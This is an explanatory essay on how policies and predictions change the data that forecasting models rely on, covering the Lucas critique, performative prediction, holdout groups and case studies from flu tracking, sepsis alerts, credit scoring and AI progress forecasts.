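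A policy action then has two effects. The direct effect is what happens if people go on believing in the current regime, and a model fitted to past data can predict it. The other effect comes from any change in their beliefs, which is what Lucas worried about. Leeper and Zha call an action modest if its direct effect is well within the range produced by ordinary past policy surprises. They use two standard deviations as a rough limit. Such an action gives people no particular reason to rethink which regime they are in, so the old model should still predict well.

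How long an action lasts can matter more than how large it is. Leeper and Zha first set money growth in the two regimes at about 3% and 13% a year, with people 98% sure they were in the slow one. In one experiment, the central bank added a little extra money every month for four years. By the end, people were only 4% sure they were still in the slow regime, and the change in their beliefs had reduced output by nearly 4%, enough to cancel the direct effect. In another experiment, the bank added the same total in four months, in monthly amounts twelve times as large. People quickly decided the regime had changed, but they changed their minds again when the extra money stopped, and after four years their beliefs had almost no remaining effect on output.

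The difference between the regimes matters too. Leeper and Zha repeated the experiments with regimes based on American data, where money growth averaged 6.4% and 9.4% a year. Four years of extra money raised output by 4% and prices by 19%, but people's beliefs hardly moved, and the old model's predictions were nearly right. This action was far from modest by the two-standard-deviation measure, so a high value on that measure means only that the old model may fail.

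All this assumes that people learn only from what the central bank does. An announcement can remove the delay, as Countrywide's did. Harrison (2014) applies Leeper and Zha's standard to announced interest rate paths, arguing that economists should rely on an estimated effect only if the announcement is unlikely to change people's beliefs about how the central bank conducts policy. An adviser predicting the effect of a new rule should therefore ask how the change compares in size and duration with earlier ones, and how many of the people affected will hear about it.

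### Predicting a new rule from past surprises

*What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) develops a method for policy changes that people will notice. It allows for their expectations without a full model of how they make decisions. The method uses policy shocks, which are unexpected departures from the central bank's usual rule. Some shocks take effect at once, and others are news that the bank will depart from its rule later. Economists can estimate from past data how inflation and output responded to each kind.

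A made-up example with two quarters shows how this works. Under the old rule, the central bank sets the interest rate equal to inflation. An oil shock will raise inflation by 3 points this quarter and 2 points the next, and interest rates by the same amounts. The bank wants to know what would happen if it raised rates by two points for each point of inflation instead. Suppose past data show the following:

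- **A surprise now** that raises this quarter's rate by 1 point lowers this quarter's inflation by 0.5 points and has no effect on the next quarter.
- **News now** that next quarter's rate will be 1 point higher lowers next quarter's inflation by 0.5 points. It also lowers this quarter's inflation by 1 point, because firms look ahead when they set prices, and so the old rule lowers this quarter's rate by 1 point.

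An older method, which the economists Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995, uses only surprises. It finds one surprise that makes the new rule hold in the first quarter, then another that makes it hold in the second. McKay and Wolf instead look for a combination of surprise and news, all in the first quarter, that makes the rule hold in both quarters. In this example, the combination is one unit of each.

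| | Rate this quarter | Inflation this quarter | Rate next quarter | Inflation next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| New rule, a surprise each quarter | 4.5 | 2.25 | 3 | 1.5 |
| New rule, surprise and news at the start | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

Both methods satisfy the new rule in both quarters, but the older one does so with a surprise each quarter, so people spend the first quarter expecting the old rule to return. If people know about the new rule from the start, inflation in the first quarter is half what it was under the old rule, even though the interest rate is the same. The older method omits this effect, so using it leads to a recommended rate that is 1.5 points too high.

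The method avoids the Lucas critique under two assumptions. A policy shock twice as large must have twice the effect, and policy must affect people's decisions only through the current and expected future path of the interest rate, whatever the reason for that path. McKay and Wolf show that many standard models meet the second condition, including some in which households differ widely or people are not fully rational. The condition fails if people infer from policy something the central bank knows and they don't. It also fails in Lucas's model of suppliers who misread price rises, because the policy rule affects how they interpret prices. McKay and Wolf add that the method suits changes in how a central bank responds to booms and recessions better than lasting changes such as a new inflation target.

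The shortage of suitable shocks is a more practical problem. An economist would in principle need 40 different kinds of shock to reproduce any possible rule over 40 quarters. McKay and Wolf had two, one with a short-lived effect on interest rates and one with a more gradual effect, and looked for the combination that came closest to each new rule. This worked well for the response to a fall in investment under several rules, but not under one that kept the interest rate fixed. A lender using the same idea would need a history of unexpected changes to its own terms, some immediate and some announced in advance, and few lenders are likely to have one.

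The older method therefore remains in use. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, considers it most credible for moderate changes over short periods. If the surprises it requires are large, persistent and all in the same direction, people may reasonably conclude that the regime has changed, and Lucas's objection applies again. The announced version accounts for expectations from the start, but it usually requires more kinds of shock.

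Even where the assumptions hold, the estimated responses are uncertain. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, compared two ways of using them to choose a path for interest rates. The first, which is common practice, treats the best estimates as true, and the second weighs all the plausible values. They measured regret, the extra loss compared with that of a policymaker who knew the true values. In simulations based on American monetary policy, the first method's median regret was almost eight times the second's when the policy worked through surprises, and three times when the central bank announced it in advance.

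Kitagawa and Martinalli also worked out what each approach would have recommended at the start of 2006. If the Federal Reserve had surprised people each quarter, both approaches called for much higher interest rates than it set. But this required large surprises for several quarters in a row, which people would probably have come to expect. If it had announced a path for rates instead, weighing all the plausible values led to a moderate rise followed by cuts. The recommendation based on the best estimates alone changed shape and even direction under an announcement.

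## When predictions change the outcomes they predict

An adviser's predictions can change the outcomes they predict, which can make its training data out of date without any new policy or outside event. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem and developed its standard mathematics in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

### A lender that raises its own default rate

Suppose 5% of a lender's borrowers default when everybody pays the same interest rate. The lender then adopts an adviser that has learned this figure, and charges extra interest in proportion to the predicted default rate. The higher payments push some borrowers into default, so that

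actual default rate = 0.05 + 0.5 × predicted default rate

A prediction of 5% therefore produces a default rate of 7.5%. The lender notices that the prediction was too low and retrains the adviser on the new loans. The adviser now predicts 7.5%, the lender raises interest again, and 8.75% of borrowers default.

| Round | Predicted rate | Actual rate | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
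| 1 | 5% | 7.5% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 8.75% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 8.75% | 9.4% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 9.4% | 9.7% | 0.3 |
| Eventually | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The default rate has doubled although nothing outside the lender has changed. By the end the predictions are exactly right, so anyone who checks only their accuracy will approve of the adviser, even though it causes half of the defaults.

### Stable models and optimal models

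Perdomo and colleagues start from a map that assigns to each model the data that appear while it is in use. They score a model by its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Write L(k, m) for the average loss of model m on the data that appear while model k is in use. A model s is performatively stable if no other model fits the data it produces any better:

L(s, s) ≤ L(s, m) for every model m

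A model o is performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the data which that other model would itself produce:

L(o, o) ≤ L(m, m) for every model m

In the loan example, a model is one number, the predicted default rate, and the stable model is 10%. To find the optimal model, we count a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, and define the loss as the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome.

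| Predicted rate | Actual rate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5% | 7.5% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |

The optimal prediction is 0%, even though it is wrong by five percentage points. It leads to no extra interest and therefore few defaults, and when nearly everyone repays, a forecast of repayment is rarely far off. Retraining will never arrive at 0%, because 5% is a better fit for borrowers who pay no extra interest.

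A model is "optimal" only with respect to the chosen loss. Here a low loss coincides with few defaults, but a model that made almost everybody default would also have a low loss, because that outcome is also easy to predict. A lender that cares about profit, or about its borrowers, would have to include those aims in the loss.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities:

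- **Sensitivity, ε (epsilon).** This is the most the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is how far one would have to move the data points, on average, to turn one set into the other.
- **Smoothness, β (beta).** This is the most the slope of the loss can change when the model or a data point changes by one unit.
- **Curvature, γ (gamma).** This is the least the slope of the loss increases for each unit by which the model moves. If the curvature is low, many models fit almost equally well, and a small change in the data can move the best one a long way.

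Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The distance to that model then shrinks each round to at most εβ/γ of its previous value. With the squared loss in the loan example, γ and β are equal, so the limit on sensitivity is 1. The sensitivity in the example is 0.5, and the error halves each round.

If each predicted percentage point instead added 1.2 points to the actual rate, the sensitivity would be above the limit. Retraining would then raise the prediction from 5% to 11%, then 18%, then 27%, and so on until the lender gave up or nearly everybody defaulted. The theorem assumes enough data in each round to find the best-fitting model exactly. With a hundred loans a month, random variation would keep changing the prediction even after the feedback had settled.

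### Warnings that prevent what they predict

The extra interest makes the lender's predictions come true, but a warning can prevent the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. A doctor who sees a high risk gives fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure may never fall. The model then appears to overestimate risk, because the record contains a high prediction and no event.

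The distortion can be large. In a hypothetical hospital, a model raises an alert for 100 patients, 40 of whom would become seriously ill without the alert. Because of the alerts, doctors treat 40 patients they would otherwise have left untreated. The treatment lowers each one's risk by 50 percentage points, which prevents 20 illnesses. Only 20 of the 100 alerts now seem correct instead of 40, although the model is as good as before.

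*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) measured this distortion in simulations where the model's true accuracy never changed. When treatment became 16 percentage points more common, the apparent share of alerts that were correct was about 65% below its true value, and the apparent share of illnesses that the model caught was about 40% below. A hospital that trusted these figures might abandon a model that was saving lives.

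Retraining a model on data that its own predictions have changed can do more harm than leaving it alone. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, discuss a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. Women with high scores take aspirin, and fewer of them become ill. A new model fitted to their records would rate similar women as fairly low-risk, and doctors who trusted it would stop prescribing the aspirin that had lowered the risk.

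Settling on a stable model doesn't solve this. In another example from Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, a patient has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment, and doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. A stable score might be 30%, because doctors who see that score give a milder treatment that leaves the patient's risk at 30%. The score is accurate, but the patient gets less treatment than a 50% risk would justify.

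The same problem could arise outside medicine. Wisconsin's education department gave schools dropout risk scores for pupils in grades 6 to 9 from 2012 to 2023, and updated the models every year using data from earlier cohorts, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). If teachers kept pupils with high scores from dropping out, later models would have given similar pupils lower risk scores.

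A harmful model can also look better after deployment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a model to reserve radiotherapy for the cancer patients expected to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though they benefit from it most. Suppose 40% of them used to survive for six months, compared with 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours. Without radiotherapy, only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive that long. The model now separates the two groups more clearly, because using it has harmed the group it ranked lower.

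A fall in ranking accuracy is just as ambiguous. If doctors used to treat nobody and now treat high-risk patients, accuracy may fall because the treatment is working. If they used to treat everybody and now treat only high-risk patients, it may fall because low-risk patients have lost a treatment they needed.

Comparing predicted with actual survival would reveal the harm in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 40% survival and only 20% of patients survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model passes this check both before and after doctors start using it, then using it has not changed the outcomes. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That seems slightly too strong, because a model could spare patients an ineffective treatment and its side effects without changing survival.

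### How good policy can hide the Phillips curve

Central banks face the same problem when they try to learn from the results of their own decisions. In *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve* (2019), Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro argued that successful monetary policy can make the Phillips curve disappear from the data even though the relationship still holds.

Suppose inflation is normally 2%, and each 1% of output above its normal level adds half a percentage point to it. A coming boom would raise output 2% above normal and inflation to 3%. The central bank sees this in time and raises interest rates, so output and inflation both stay normal. If it always succeeds, the output and inflation data will show no booms.

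Rising oil prices are harder to offset. If they would push inflation to 4%, the central bank might accept output 1% below normal to bring it down to 3.5%. The data would then show high inflation alongside low output, even though lower output reduces inflation.

In Lucas's example, the trade-off disappears because people come to expect the inflation. In McLeay and Tenreyro's argument, the trade-off still exists, and the bank relies on it when raising interest rates to stop a boom. An adviser that learned from past data might conclude that booms don't cause inflation and recommend ignoring the next one, which would then raise inflation. Rossi (2021) cites this argument in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* as a reason reduced-form models may fail to predict the variables that policymakers target.

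McLeay and Tenreyro looked for the missing Phillips curve in data from American cities. The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it can't offset a boom in a single city, and the curve was easier to see in the city data.

### Separating the adviser's influence from outside changes

To measure an adviser's influence, we have to know what would have happened without the adviser. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the mathematics of Perdomo and colleagues leaves this case out, because it compares deployed models only with one another.

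The most direct solution is a holdout group, a random set of people whose treatment doesn't depend on the adviser. The lender could charge some borrowers the old flat interest rate and compare their defaults with everybody else's. If the default rate was 5% before the adviser arrived, the comparison would read as follows:

| Default rate with the adviser | Default rate in the holdout group | Explanation |
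|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | An outside change, such as a recession |
| 10% | 5% | The adviser's influence |
| 10% | 7% | Two points from an outside change, three from the adviser |

Collecting enough outcomes to identify the cause takes time. If the lender sees 100 loan outcomes a month and holds out a tenth of its borrowers, it will have 120 outcomes from that group after a year. It should expect six defaults among them if the adviser caused the whole increase and twelve if a recession did, and chance can easily hide that difference.

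In medicine, the holdout group also raises an ethical problem. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which patients in the holdout group can still have every treatment, but their doctors don't see the risk scores. A doctor who believes a score is useful would normally have a duty to consider it. Ansari and colleagues add that once a tool is part of ordinary care, withholding it may put patients at risk.

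Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that holding no one out can be less ethical, since everyone then eventually receives inaccurate scores. They calculate that with a well-chosen size for the held-out group, the total cost grows in proportion to the population raised to the power of 2/3, so a population eight times as large has only about four times the cost. The result assumes that the true risks keep drifting and that more accurate scores lead to better treatment.

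Chislett and colleagues compare three ways to choose the group. Random selection gives the most representative data, but asking for consent would probably make the data less representative, because people who agree tend to differ from those who refuse. Selecting whole hospitals lets each doctor treat all patients alike, but makes care depend on where people live. Using volunteers best respects patients' choices, but they are unlikely to resemble the population. Hospitals can't avoid the problem by using patients who received a score but no treatment, because the score influenced who went untreated.

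Another option is to vary the advice at random instead of withholding it. The lender could charge one randomly chosen group the interest that goes with a predicted default rate of 4%, and another the interest for 8%. If 7% of the first group and 9% of the second default, each percentage point added to the prediction raises the actual default rate by half a point, and the default rate with no extra interest should be about 5%. This estimate assumes the effect is linear, and the method makes some borrowers pay more by chance.

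Estimating the feedback also makes the stated margins of error more accurate. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) found that ignoring strong feedback produced 95% ranges that contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. In both of the paper's practical settings, the feedback was fairly mild, and allowing for it widened the ranges only slightly.

Records of how people responded to predictions can sometimes replace an experiment. Ansari and colleagues estimate how many illnesses a model has prevented by multiplying the number of extra treatments by the effect of each one, then add this estimate to the number of illnesses that occurred. In the made-up hospital, 40 extra treatments that each lower the risk by 50 percentage points prevent 20 illnesses. Adding these to the 20 that occurred gives the true figure of 40 correct alerts in 100.

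The correction worked well in simulations, but it requires a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect and assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts. Chislett and colleagues doubt that many hospitals could supply the records it needs. British hospitals often lack the necessary systems, and even complete records don't show how much a score influenced a surgeon's decision to operate.

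### Similar advice to many people

A holdout group can fail to reveal the effect of advice if the advice also affects the people in that group. Suppose a chat assistant has learned that a road is usually empty and recommends it to a thousand drivers on the same morning. The road fills up and delays everyone on it, including drivers who never asked the assistant, so comparing the two groups shows no difference. The advice would have been right for any one driver, but it is wrong because they all follow it at once. Measuring its effect would require comparing whole towns with and without the assistant.

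Field measurements of this effect are scarce, and most of the evidence comes from laboratories and simulations. In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025), people chose how much to produce in a market where their profits also depended on what others produced. Some received individual advice that favoured collusion. They consistently produced less than they would have in normal competition and earned higher profits, so the advice changed the market it was about. Participants also adjusted their behaviour as they learned the game, so advice could affect experienced traders differently.

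Language models that make decisions themselves may be worse than people at choosing differently from one another. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) reports an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when the rules rewarded different ones, whereas people's choices began to diverge. The paper also simulated a freight market where prices, capacities and ratings responded to the models' choices. The models agreed strongly at first, but how long this lasted depended on the market's rules.

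Using several different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026) used 15 borrowers run by small language models from three families. When all the borrowers saw the same three options in the same order, the market's total debt moved towards whichever option came first. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) simulated traders, also using three model families, and found that how a news event was described could change which families traded at all. To learn how varied a market's decisions are, a regulator would therefore have to examine the decisions themselves, since the number of models in use can be misleading.

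## Four cases in flu tracking, hospital alerts, credit scores and AI forecasts

In the loan example, a recession, a relief scheme or the adviser's own influence can double the default rate, and the reader knows which one did. When a real system goes wrong, the cause is harder to establish, and sometimes nobody has measured the error.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008, Google launched Flu Trends, which used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published this figure, but with a delay of about two weeks. Google's engineers looked for search terms whose popularity had risen and fallen with the CDC figure in earlier years, and assumed that this pattern would continue.

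The match between search terms and flu was weak from the start. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Parable of Google Flu* that the engineers chose from 50 million search terms to fit only 1,152 data points. With that many candidates, some terms will fit by chance, and others, such as those about high school basketball, will fit because they are popular in winter. In 2009 a new strain of flu spread outside the usual season, and Flu Trends missed it.

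Google's revised model erred in the other direction, overestimating flu visits. In February 2013 the journal Nature reported that its estimates were more than double the CDC's. According to Lazer, they were 130% too high at that winter's peak. Lazer and colleagues found that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, so the error began well before that winter. Anyone could have seen this by comparing the Flu Trends and CDC figures, which were both public.

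A popular explanation was that alarming news reports had led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues doubted that this could explain an error lasting more than two years, and thought changes to the search engine were a more likely cause. Google had started to suggest related searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Both changes could increase searches for flu terms without any rise in illness. The evidence for this is circumstantial, because Google never published the model's full list of search terms and outsiders couldn't rerun it.

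If they are right, the relationship between illness and searching changed while flu itself behaved normally. This looks a little like performative prediction, since one part of Google changed the behaviour that another part was measuring. But the change could have happened even if the flu estimates influenced nobody, so it belongs with changes in the outside world.

The error lasted because Flu Trends didn't use recent CDC figures. One week's error predicted the next week's well, so even a crude adjustment for recent errors, like those Lucas saw forecasters make, would have helped. In a test by Lazer and colleagues, Flu Trends was wrong by 0.49 percentage points on average, and a forecast from older CDC figures alone was wrong by 0.31 points. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23 points, so the searches did contain useful information. Google reworked the model in the autumn of 2013,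 but *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, the same researchers' review of the following season, found that it still had problems. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

### Sepsis alerts in the first COVID-19 wave

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a risk score from a patient's electronic record and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts because nurses said they were getting too many.

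In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted sepsis model alerts at that hospital and 23 others. They lined up the records by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Week starting, relative to the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
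| Same day | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last column came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which kept healthier patients at home, rather than from the virus's symptoms. Even if daily alerts had stayed at 953, the fall in patients to 6,634 would have raised the share from 9% to 14%. The rest of the rise, to 21%, came from 410 additional alerts a day.

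Wong and colleagues didn't test the model's accuracy, so their figures measure the burden on staff and don't show whether the alerts were wrong. Finlayson and colleagues, who described the Michigan case in a medical journal in 2021, regarded the alerts as spurious and argued that COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A feverish patient in 2019 quite often had a bacterial infection, but in April 2020 a virus was the more likely cause.

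Some of the additional alerts may have been right, however, because COVID-19 can cause sepsis. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) found that the virus caused sepsis in 28.2% of infected patients at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. Wong and colleagues note that even a correct alert could be unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacteria.

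More sepsis alone probably can't explain why the share of patients with an alert more than doubled. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a later evaluation covering nearly 32,000 hospital stays, found that a sepsis model raised an alert for 62% of patients with sepsis and 12.4% of those without. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays, so about 14% of all stays had an alert. As a rough estimate, if the alert rates for the two groups stayed the same, nearly a third of all patients would need to have sepsis for that share to double. That is more than Shappell and colleagues found even among patients with COVID-19. It is more likely that patients without sepsis also began to set off alerts more often, either because they were sicker than usual or because COVID-19 resembles sepsis in the data the model uses.

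The cause was therefore a very abrupt outside change, but the pandemic doesn't explain all of the model's problems. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* cites a Michigan study of almost 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, which found that the model had already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, reports that only 12% of the model's alerts were correct. A hospital that compared the spring of 2020 only with the months before it would have used a poor standard.

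Later evaluations of other sepsis models have had mixed results. The model with the 62% detection rate still raised six false alerts for every true one, largely because sepsis is rare. The intensive care review also describes a system called TREWS, studied in more than 590,000 patient encounters. When staff responded to its alerts within three hours, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they didn't. Staff may respond faster to some kinds of patient than others, so the alerts might not account for the whole difference.

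Slow change can also add up without causing a sudden flood of alerts. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have in 2008 to 2010. Nurses would be much less likely to notice seven extra false alarms that built up gradually over seven years than a sudden flood.

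### Credit scores and the student-loan pause

An American credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt, based mainly on their past payments. In March 2020 the government paused payments on federal student loans. Lenders that granted other kinds of pandemic relief also had to report borrowers as up to date if they had been up to date before. Student-loan payments fell due again in October 2023, but for another year missed payments did not appear as delinquencies on borrowers' credit records. The first of these delinquencies appeared in early 2025.

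During those years, a clean record could mean that a borrower had paid or hadn't needed to. Suppose that out of 100 borrowers, 75 keep up their student-loan payments and 4% of them will default on their next car loan. The other 25 fall behind, and 30% of them will default. If missed payments go on the record, borrowers with clean records have a default rate of 4%. If missed payments don't go on the record, all 100 borrowers have clean records and their default rate is 10.5%. No borrower has become riskier, but a score that treats a clean record as a sign of 4% risk now greatly underestimates the default rate.

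When reporting resumed, the share of student debt at least 90 days overdue rose from less than 1% at the end of 2024 to almost 8% in the first quarter of 2025 and about 10% in the second, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which follows a large sample of credit records. The bank's researchers found that 2.2 million newly delinquent borrowers lost more than 100 points from their credit scores, on a scale from roughly 300 to 850, and about a million of them lost at least 150. Before these drops, 2.4 million of the newly delinquent borrowers had scores above 620, good enough for many car loans and credit cards.

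A lender that monitored only these records would conclude that a break began in early 2025, when one was actually ending. Many of the borrowers had stopped paying months earlier, but their missed payments appeared in the records all at once. An adviser that read the jump as a sudden collapse in household finances would be wrong about both the date and the cause.

A policy caused this by removing information from the records and by giving borrowers less reason to pay, since a missed payment no longer damaged their credit. Only the second effect is the response that Lucas described. In the survey by Koustas and colleagues, borrowers who expected further pauses were more likely to be delinquent later, which suggests that the response was real. But the New York Fed's figures can't separate borrowers who chose not to pay from those who couldn't afford to, and they don't show how much lenders lost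 by relying on inflated scores.

This was the easiest of the four cases to foresee. The government had announced when the protection would end, and in March 2025 the New York Fed warned that more than nine million borrowers could face large falls in their scores. An adviser could have learned of the problem by reading the rules, before any outcome data arrived. Because of the same rules, records from 2020 to 2024 contain almost no student-loan delinquencies, so a model trained on them could easily underestimate how common delinquencies are.

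### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters often predict AI progress by extending past trends, and recently this has made most of them too cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd, who had been more optimistic than most.

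| What was forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes people | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
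| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had put the chance of AI solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

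One of Todd's mistakes was to underestimate how fast steady exponential growth raises a test score. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months, a forecaster who expects two more points every six months will predict 10% after another year and a half. If the score keeps doubling, it will reach 32%. The forecaster's error is fitting a straight line to exponential growth, not using stale data, because the process hasn't changed.

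The other mistake did involve a structural break. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. A halfway forecast is almost certain to be wrong, since one trend or the other will probably continue, but it is a reasonable way to limit the error when both seem equally likely. The fault would be to keep predicting the midpoint as results increasingly favor one trend. Todd reports that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

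Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the same break with four measures of AI ability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted the later data. On three measures, two straight lines described the data best: one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

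The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where developers can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other skills may not have improved as quickly. An adviser asked how soon AI will be able to negotiate a contract shouldn't assume that the new rate for mathematics applies.

### A second acceleration in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI released data suggesting another break. The data, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), are the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to the 13 models in that record. The lines meet in February 2026.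 Loss fell by 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast. Anyone extending the earlier line would have expected a year's improvement at the new rate to take about seven years.

The multiple is uncertain because few of the models came after the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. It adds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) mentions a concern that the bend in the curve comes from how OpenAI measured loss, and that there was little test data, although its author doubts this explanation.

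Even if the acceleration is real, it may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the steep section reflects catching up, and a forecaster who extends it will overshoot. Alternatively, the break may be lasting because research is now moving faster. Both explanations fit the 13 points, but they imply very different forecasts for 2027.

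The trend in loss also changed at a different time from the trends in measures of ability. Loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models became far more capable. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. An adviser that tracked only loss would therefore have missed the break in 2024. Tracking only general ability would have missed the break in 2026, since Techkoll reports that METR found no matching change in two indexes of general ability.

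Averaging across companies can also hide when a trend changed. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), separated the trends by company and found that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. The field's two apparent accelerations might therefore be one change in training methods that the two companies adopted at different times.

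The best-supported explanation for the 2024 break is new training methods, which are an outside change from the forecasters' point of view. Forecasts might also have sped up progress by attracting investment, but none of these analyses tests that.

### The opposite error

Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but by less than the others were too pessimistic. Todd suggests that expecting the leaders' predictions for the next six months to come true within six to 18 months would have worked pretty well. That error is small in months, but at the far end, things took three times as long as predicted. Some of the boldest predictions failed outright. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed a forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the loudest claims, so the success rate it reports, one in five, isn't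 typical of company leaders in general.

Leaders can see unreleased models, which may have helped them, but they also have a commercial reason to promise a lot. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will look perceptive after an acceleration, whether or not they saw it coming. The leaders' record in this period is therefore weak evidence that they would notice a slowdown.

Forecasters can also overestimate progress by assuming that a fast trend in one measure applies to another. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that AI should be able to complete, extrapolated from test scores, with what OpenAI and Google measured in their own research work. The extrapolated lengths were 33 and 41 times too long. Those in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, were 111 and 114 times too long. Yet the same scenario had the largest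 AI company earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

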